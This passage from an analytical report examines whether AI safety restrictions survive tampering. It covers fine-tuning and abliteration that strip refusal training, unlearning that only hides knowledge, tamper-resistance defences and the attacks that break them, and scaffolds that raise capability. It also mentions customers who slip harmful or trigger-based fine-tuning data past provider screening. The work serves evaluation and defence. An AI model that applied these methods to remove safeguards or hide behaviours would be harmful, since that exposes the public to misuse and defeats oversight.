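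Young tested whether newer models are harder to edit by comparing an older and a newer release in each of five pairs. After one class of edits, the share of refusals the newer model kept ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. After another method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Young gave every model the same limited search budget, so a model that kept its refusals in these tests might still lose them to a more persistent user or to ordinary fine-tuning. An inspector cannot tell from a model's size or release date how well it resists editing, and has to try removing the refusals.

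Most users don't need to do this fine-tuning themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards already exist. Hadley's organisation included two models with their safeguards removed, both from public repositories, in its test, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

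Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. Hadley calls this a "logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough chips could host a version without the safety training and sell access to it.

### Fine-tuning sold by a provider

Researchers removed safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and later from GPT-4, both through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights does not address the more fundamental weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* instead concludes from similar evidence that removing safeguards is far cheaper with public weights and cannot be reversed.

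The second view is more convincing, because a provider has several chances to stop the customer. Besides using its usual filters and account bans, it can screen the training data and repeat the refusal test on the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. The developer of an open-weight model can run that test only before release.

These checks can fail. Hossain and colleagues describe research in which customers wrote training data that looked harmless to the screening system, or mixed a little harmful data into a large harmless set. Some trained the model to show a behaviour only when given a particular cue, and a repeated refusal test could easily miss that behaviour.

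Providers can also withhold fine-tuning for their strongest models, so a customer who gets past the checks has a weaker model to misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). OpenAI offered it for its GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, but not for GPT-5.

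### Designed compliance or a default for ordinary users

An open-weight model with refusal training clearly meets two of the three conditions in the definition. It refuses inspectors and ordinary users alike, and the people a rule would target can cheaply restore the capability. The third condition is that the developer shaped the product to fit a criterion, but often no such criterion exists. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets no minimum refusal rate.

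When a model doesn't have to pass a restriction's test, its refusal training is better described as a default. Someone who builds a homework helper on an open-weight model doesn't want it to explain explosives to children, so they have no reason to remove the refusals. The safeguard works for that person unless their own fine-tuning weakens it by accident.

The description changes once a developer offers the refusal rate as evidence that a release is safe against misuse. The 2023 results are well known, so it would be hard for a developer to claim that the fine-tuning was unforeseen. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found that Alibaba had published low rates of compliance with harmful requests for Qwen2.5, apparently without trying to remove the model's safeguards first. Such figures accurately measure the model's default behavior but reveal very little about what a determined user could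 make it do. If a law allowed the release of any model that refused 95 percent of dangerous requests, a developer who trained a model to reach 95 percent and published its weights would fit the pattern exactly.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is harder to classify because the Chinese company set its own condition for release, which no outside rule required. Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company worked with vetted security partners during that time and then published the weights. Once the weights were public, users could remove any refusals Z.ai had added, so the delay would have been more useful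 for letting the partners find and repair flaws before attackers had the model.

### How soon open models catch up

The refusals of closed models matter less once an open-weight model can do the same things. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the institute estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months in December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

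UK AISI treats the gap, about half a year by these estimates, as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

Attackers may not need to remove any refusals. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model UK AISI tested for that estimate, refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

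However, K3 was much less successful than the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Removing K3's refusals would not have made it as capable as those models.

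## Testing whether a capability was removed or only hidden

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so researchers have also tried to delete that knowledge through *unlearning*, which is further training applied to a finished model. Afterwards, the model may do no better than guessing on questions about dangerous viruses. But a model that still had the knowledge and had only stopped using it would get the same low score.

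To tell whether a capability was removed or only hidden, testers can compare how much training it takes to restore it to the treated model with how much it takes to teach it to a comparable model that never had it. The closer the ratio is to 1, the more of the capability was removed. Suppose a fresh model needs 10,000 training steps to learn a body of virology. If a model treated with unlearning regains it in 100 steps, the ratio is 0.01, so nearly all of the knowledge was still there. If it needs 9,000 steps, the ratio is 0.9, so most of the knowledge was gone.

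Removal in this sense means that teaching the capability to the treated model is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. The capability can still be regained, since anyone with the right texts and enough chips can teach a model virology.

### Two models with the same answers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested how much a model's answers reveal about whether a capability was removed. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a control model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control on both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. Judged by answers alone, this is the best result an unlearning method could achieve.

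When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the control, was about as slow as the control. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to forget multiplication and division. In both experiments, they tried several training settings and compared the models at the settings that worked best for relearning.

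A test of the bilingual model's answers would have found no Korean, and the researchers could tell that the model had retained the language only because they had a control. Training controls from scratch was practical because the models were very small, with 100 million weights in the language experiment.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

If an evaluator retrains an unlearned model on a list of facts and then asks about the same facts, a high score may only show that the model learned them during retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They retrained the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could make the model willing to answer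 such questions again, but it could not teach the model the answers it was tested on.

Deeb and Roger also state what complete removal would mean. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had removed the date, the weights after unlearning would not differ predictably between the two worlds. The mutual information between the weights and the answer would be zero. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so they estimate it from the accuracy on the remaining facts.

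For comparison, they retrained the original model in the same way and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining.

The experiments covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Retraining used 628 questions. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when it cut the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects to 25 percent, retraining recovered most of the historical dates.

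The result was different for facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were birthdays of fictional people. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent. Random guessing among four answers is right 25 percent of the time, so these models had regained little or nothing. Developers who test an unlearning method on facts they have just added may therefore overestimate how well it works.

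A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it was removed, because each fact might be hidden separately, so that uncovering some does not uncover the others. The method also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used to test skills such as programming.

### Tampering as a way to evaluate models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared more methods, using eight kinds of unlearning to suppress biological knowledge in Llama 3. This gave them 65 models at different stages of unlearning. They then tried eleven ways to restore the knowledge, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activations. They measured this knowledge using the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction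 Proxy (WMDP), which has multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to, but short of, what a weapon-maker would need. Random guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | WMDP biology after unlearning (%) | After the best prompt (%) | After the best tampering (%) | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
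| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

After representation rerouting, prompts raised the score by just 2 points and tampering raised it by 40, so an evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the method had removed the knowledge. All the fine-tuning in the study took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

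Che and colleagues' result is convincing even though they had no control model that had never learned the biology. They fine-tuned on biology papers, not on the test questions, and 128 passages can hardly teach a model enough to answer hundreds of expert questions.

They also found that tampering is useful for evaluating closed models, whose users can change only the prompt. Fine-tuning brought out at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt methods on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a confidential prompt method from UK AISI on 60. A developer who fine-tunes a model before release therefore gets a cautious estimate of what users might later extract with undiscovered prompts.

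Later studies also found that the knowledge comes back. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods slowed relearning under certain training settings, but none prevented it once testers tried enough settings. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which suggests that the unlearning had suppressed both subjects through one general mechanism.

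Some models resist retraining because unlearning has badly damaged their behaviour in general. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that retraining raised the accuracy of models treated with RMU and a variant of it by 27 and 30 points, but that other models regained little because of such damage. The conversation scores in the table above suggest that TAR, the only method there that withstood tampering, has the same problem.

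### Training a model to resist tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best-known attempt to make hidden knowledge expensive to recover. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning and then repeat a cycle 750 times:

1. They simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to restore the knowledge.
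2. They measure how well the attacked model handles dangerous text.
3. They adjust the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's performance on harmless text.

The result depends heavily on what the training rewards in the third step. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded large errors on dangerous text, the model made huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the simulated attacker then recovered quickly. They got a lasting effect by rewarding uncertainty, which made the attacked model spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words.

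They tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long:

| WMDP subject | No defence (%) | TAR before attacks (%) | TAR after attacks, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

With four other methods, the biology score after the attacks averaged between 61 and 66 percent. TAR reduced the model's general knowledge by about 11 points on average across the three subjects.

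The average of 35.2 percent makes the biology defence look stronger than it was. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the score at 30 percent or below, but six raised it above 50 percent, and the most successful raised it to 68 percent, almost as high as the undefended model's score. Someone who wants the knowledge can try several attacks and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied between types of fine-tuning, and argue that developers could patch such weaknesses one by one.

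In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then showed that an attack that had failed could succeed on another try. Using the published TAR model and the original code, they ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the order of the training examples. The defence failed in some runs. It also failed after other small changes, such as using a different program for the same fine-tuning. A second defence, RepNoise, failed in the same way. In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR worked from some random starting points but not others.

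Che and colleagues had more trouble breaking TAR. Only one of their nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's biology score by more than 10 points. These findings are consistent if an attack's success depends partly on chance. If an attack works one time in five, the attacker needs five runs on average, so the defence multiplies the average computing cost by five. This increases K, but only by a small amount when a run costs a few dollars.

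### Cheaper changes than fine-tuning

A safeguard trained against fine-tuning may do little against other changes. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer safeguard, SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. They tried two simple changes that need no training, including abliteration, on versions of the safeguards meant to protect a model's refusals.

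The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the safeguard, the model and the test. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, abliteration alone had this effect:

| Test | SEAM, before and after (%) | TAR, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2, 73 | 5, 26 |
| AdvBench | 0, 96 | 4, 62 |
| HarmBench | 1, 93 | 29, 33 |

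TAR held up better, but the model with TAR complied with 29 percent of HarmBench requests before any tampering, more than the same model without it. TAR's advantage on HarmBench is also uncertain, because Kuo and colleagues report compliance after abliteration as 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another.

A request counted as successful if any of up to 96 variants of abliteration worked, which favours the attacker. With a single variant chosen in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails fell from 73 to 58 percent against SEAM and from 26 to 6 percent against TAR. An attacker using abliteration therefore needs almost no searching to defeat SEAM, but still has to search for a variant that works against TAR.

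*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes similar failures in three other open-weight models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one with safety built into its pretraining. It recommends that developers test how models respond to changes in prompts, internal activations and weights before releasing them.

K is the cost of the cheapest restoration route, so a developer who measures only the route that a safeguard was trained to block will overestimate K. The safeguards in these two studies also acted on the model's willingness to help and left its knowledge intact, so that knowledge was still available through any other route.

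### Models that never learned the material

The strongest evidence of removal comes from models that were never trained on the dangerous text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered the data before pretraining. It compiled a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats and flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8 percent of the pretraining data and 9 percent of the data for a shorter final stage. A milder version ran the final stage's flagged documents through a small language model and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

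O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the unfiltered one and did just as well on other subjects. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full WMDP biology test, so to limit the effect of guessing, they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

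The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

Apart from whatever the filter missed, a filtered model never learned the subject, so it is the control in the definition of removal. The experiment is therefore evidence about K₀, which is what it takes to teach the subject to a model that doesn't know it. This takes little compute. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which costs little more than $100 at a few dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

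They expect the training text to be the harder part. WMDP's developers put the cost of its datasets and questions at more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good collection of training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert work. Text about actual weapons may be even harder to obtain. However, nobody has measured how good the text would have to be, and one group could collect it and share either the text or the retrained model.

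Filtering also does not stop a model from using knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another language model, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to read a scientific text and draw conclusions from it. A user who already has the documents therefore needs almost no effort to restore the capability, although such a user could also read them without a model.

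The models were small and weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and the researchers tested their knowledge only with set questions. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. In other studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant.

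For a large developer, the main difficulty is labeling the data correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to filtering: steering dangerous knowledge into a chosen set of weights during pretraining, then deleting those weights. It cites work in which this kind of training succeeded even though the developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, too few for filtering to work.

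Lee and colleagues describe another method that needs fewer labels. They first unlearn a capability, then damage the weights with random noise, and finally train the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. In their small experiments, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as filtering and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

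### A curve instead of two scores

Most evaluations compare a model's score before and after tampering. The difference can mislead when models start at different scores. If retraining raises one model from 25 to 50 percent and another from 45 to 55, the second gains less but leaves the attacker with more knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at nearly equal starting scores and judges them by accuracy on held-out facts after retraining.

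Two scores also say nothing about how much work lay between them. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure a model every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. At each point they calculate

tamper resistance score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × general capability,

where general capability is the average accuracy on three ordinary tests. They multiply the two so that a model cannot score well by being safe and useless. The area under the curve of these scores is the tamper resistance integral, and the published values appear to be averages per step.

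Take two invented models whose general capability stays at 0.6 throughout. Both start at 30 percent on the biology questions and end at 70, so their resistance score falls from 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. One of them holds out for 400 steps and the other for 50. A before-and-after comparison rates them equally, but their averages over 500 steps are

(400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.18) ÷ 500 = 0.37

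(50 × 0.42 + 450 × 0.18) ÷ 500 = 0.20.

Among the eleven real models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, TAR came last, scoring 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Its safety score averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8 percent of the biology questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25 percent, and TAR's general capability score averaged just 0.144, so the model had probably lost the ability to give a proper answer at all.

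The ranking is less useful as a measure of removal. The top-scoring model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with 0.358, had no special defence against tampering, and a small Qwen model came second. A model that knows little biology scores well on safety even if nothing was removed. The best of the defended Llama models beat an undefended one by only 0.321 to 0.316, on tests of 100 questions each. The integral also reduces the curve to one number again, so a consistently mediocre model can tie with one that resists well at first and then collapses. The curve itself is more informative, especially when compared with that of a control model that never learned the subject. If the control also needed about 400 steps to reach 70 percent, the first invented model above would have lost its knowledge, but if the control needed 40,000, that knowledge would only have been hidden.

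### What a claim of removal should report

A developer who claims to have removed a capability should give enough detail for others to estimate K ÷ K₀:

- the curve of the capability during retraining, next to that of a comparable model that never had it, with results on facts that the retraining did not include
- the best result that any attempt achieved, with the number of attempts and random seeds
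- general ability at every point on the curve, so that readers can recognise a broken model
- the kinds of change that the testers tried, including cheap ones such as abliteration, and what each cost in computation, data and expert time
- the model's score when the prompt contains the missing knowledge

Qi and colleagues suggest wording such a claim like a safe's burglary rating. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not mean that nobody can open the safe. A developer could similarly state that a model withstood fine-tuning on a specified amount of text by a team with specified skills and a specified budget.

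The control is the hardest item to supply, because training a model that never had the capability requires a second pretraining run, which would be far too expensive for the largest models. A developer could instead apply the same treatment to a small model and train a small control beside it, as Lee and colleagues did, but nobody knows how well the results carry over to larger models. The cheaper test by Deeb and Roger needs only the original model and a few hundred questions. It can show that a claim of removal is false, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. However, a model that passes may still hold the knowledge in a form the test did not reach.

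## Capability added by tools, agent software and other models

A user can increase what a model can do without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to a search engine, letting it run programs, giving it a hundred attempts instead of one, or pairing it with another model. An inspector who tested the model alone again would get the same passing score, M below m*, while the capability of the whole system, C, might have risen above c*.

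### How the same weights can do more

A model's output depends on its weights and the text in its prompt. Search and retrieval programs look up documents related to a question and copy useful passages into the prompt, so the model can find the answer there instead of relying on its weights. The models trained on filtered data used passages about biological threats in this way.

Code execution moves work from the model to an ordinary program. A model that predicts the digits of a long multiplication one token at a time often gets a digit wrong. If it writes a short program instead, the computer calculates the answer exactly. Any error messages go back into the prompt, where they help the model correct the program.

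Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds only occasionally. Suppose a model solves a task in 5 percent of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92.

A test with one attempt would most likely record a failure. A user who makes many attempts may get a success, but still has to find it among the failures. A programmer can run each candidate program to see whether it works, while someone who wants help with chemistry may lack the expertise to tell which answer is right. The gain from repeated attempts is also smaller than the formula implies, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

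Longer reasoning lets the model write down an intermediate result and build on it, much as a person does long division on paper.

A scaffold can also divide a task among several copies of a model, with one copy planning, others carrying out the steps and another checking them. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the task in about 12 percent of attempts (0.9^20). A checker that catches and repairs half the errors raises this to about 36 percent (0.95^20).

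Finally, a second model can contribute a skill that the first lacks, or comply with a request that the first refuses.

### Gains expressed as training compute

These methods improve scores on different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They calculated it as follows:

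1. Record a model's training compute and its score on a test.
2. Add the improvement, such as a web browser, and record the new score.
3. Estimate how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide that amount by the model's actual training compute.

Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

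| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser | more than 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 | none | 10 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Agent with memory and subtasks | more than 10 | none | about 80 |

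Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised test scores as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some matched an increase of more than 20 times. They took the scores from published papers and ran no experiments themselves, so many of the figures are lower limits, and they had little confidence in any single one. Each gain also applies only to the tests used to measure it. A calculator that makes a model as good at arithmetic as one with 20 times the training compute doesn't improve its essays, so the gains in the table can't be multiplied to get a total. The figures cover models from 2023 and earlier, but they were early evidence of how much a rule can miss if it counts only the operations in training.

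### The same model in different scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much a model's score depends on its scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace gave five models 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

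- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool
- a team of three roles, all played by the same model, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries it out and a rater reviews the work
- a planner that writes a complete plan, followed by an executor that carries it out

The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold.

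| Model | Level 1 (percentage points) | Level 2 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus answered 56 percent correctly with ReAct and 84 percent with the team of three roles. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's three models, this prediction held at Level 1, but at Level 2 the most capable model had the widest gap between scaffolds.

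These figures exclude runs in which a software fault affected Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong answers shrinks the gap for Opus at Level 2 from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had different tools, including an interactive browser in place of a search tool. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and in Starace's statistical model they helped Opus by almost the same amount. Much of the 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. A tester who wants to know what users could achieve needs to vary both the tools and the scaffold.

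More structure did not always help. With the separate planner and executor, Haiku answered 23 percent of the easier questions, about half as many as with its best scaffold.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds to help weaker ones answer questions about what the people in a story believe or want. Each strong model could test its scaffold on 195 questions with answers before Qian and colleagues ran it on a set of 3,900. The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 49 percent without a scaffold. Over 57 runs with scaffolds it averaged 76 percent, and the best run reached 91 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62 percent without a scaffold.

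In some of the best runs, though, the weak model did almost nothing. One scaffold by Opus 4.7 answered every question with ordinary code and scored 88 percent, and one by GPT-5.5 answered 99 percent of them that way and scored 90. The strong models had written programs that used the fixed patterns in many of the stories. A user gets the right answers either way, but the result is weak evidence of how well the scaffolds would do on tasks without such patterns. The code could answer only about a third of the questions about free-flowing dialogue.

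The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less, rising from 76 to 87 percent on average. It did worse with a scaffold than without one in 9 of 20 combinations of scaffold-writer and test, mostly on questions it already answered well. A user may not need a stronger model to write the scaffold, since GPT-5.4-mini's score rose by 17 to 22 points when it wrote its own.

### More computation for each task

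Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, counting both the text it reads and the text it writes. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, which were run alongside separate tests by the security company Irregular. About 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

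A run at the highest limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If a model solves a task once in 20 such runs, a success costs around $200. The restoration cost, K, is easy to estimate because it is mostly the cost of tokens. UK AISI also found that operators need no particular technical skill to use larger budgets. In its tests on two simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

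Another measure of the effect is the time horizon, which UK AISI defines as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. According to *More compute, more capability*, published in July, the horizon of the best models on narrow cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A low limit reduces success most on the longest tasks because they need the most tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. One of the simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model did so with less than 30 million tokens.

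The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to progress. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who kept the old limit would underestimate new models by a growing margin.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design behind many of these results. The researchers tested six models on five benchmarks and added data from UK AISI's cyber tests, for 12 models in all. Each model could use between 5 and 30 million tokens per task on the five main benchmarks, summarise its earlier work when its prompt became too long, and submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been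 saved.

The benefits depended on the kind of task:

- Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25 percent. For maths and academic questions the gain was about 22 percent.
- On HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.
- Submitting more than one answer helped on all five main benchmarks. Learning whether an answer was correct helped most with academic questions and one of the software benchmarks.
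- Several separate attempts helped most with plain questions and least with tasks in which the model works step by step in a computer environment.

A model that gets feedback on whether each of its many answers is correct can succeed partly by guessing. Someone attacking a computer gets the same feedback, because they can see whether the attack worked. Users who want medical or chemical advice usually can't check it as easily, so a score obtained with this feedback may overstate how much the model would help them.

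### What scaffolds do to measured safety

A scaffold might also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models on four tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user, and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered directly, in a ReAct loop, in a setup where a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, or in a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers.

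Across 60,112 answers, the average safety score was 75.9 percent for direct questions, 75.1 for ReAct, 75.0 with a critic and 68.6 for map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within 2 points of each other as equivalent, so the averages for ReAct and the critic counted as equivalent to the average for direct questions. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points.

Much of that drop came from the format of the questions. Three of the tests were multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras restored them in a further trial on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness:

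| Model | Safe answers when asked directly | With map-reduce | With the options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The scaffold itself may cause the remaining loss, but the split is approximate because restoring the options also changed the instructions to each copy. In a separate trial where every copy received the whole question, 772 of 1,100 answers to multiple-choice questions were safe or correct, the same number as without a scaffold.

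Even without a scaffold, the average safety score rose when Gringras made multiple-choice questions open-ended, by 5 points for bias, 6 for truthfulness and 20 for flattery. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because another model judged the open-ended answers. Scores on factual questions about AI did not clearly change, but there were only ten such questions.

The effects varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the flattery test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold harmless with one model will be harmless with another.

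Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, reached a similar conclusion with a smaller experiment. They tested three models with four versions of the standing instructions, which served as scaffolds, and left the weights unchanged. Two raters scored 180 conversations without knowing which instructions the model had received. One score, from 0 to 2, measured how well an answer helped the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. Instructions to provide such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four versions, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest with no special instructions.

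The questions were the same in every condition, so their format cannot explain the change in Claude's answers. But each average comes from only 12 conversations, and an answer that is hard to check isn't necessarily dangerous. Gringras's results are only slightly closer to what this field's restrictions cover, since just 125 of the test prompts were requests that a model should refuse. Neither experiment shows whether a model that refuses to help with weapons would still refuse in a scaffold.

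### Models that pass separately and fail together

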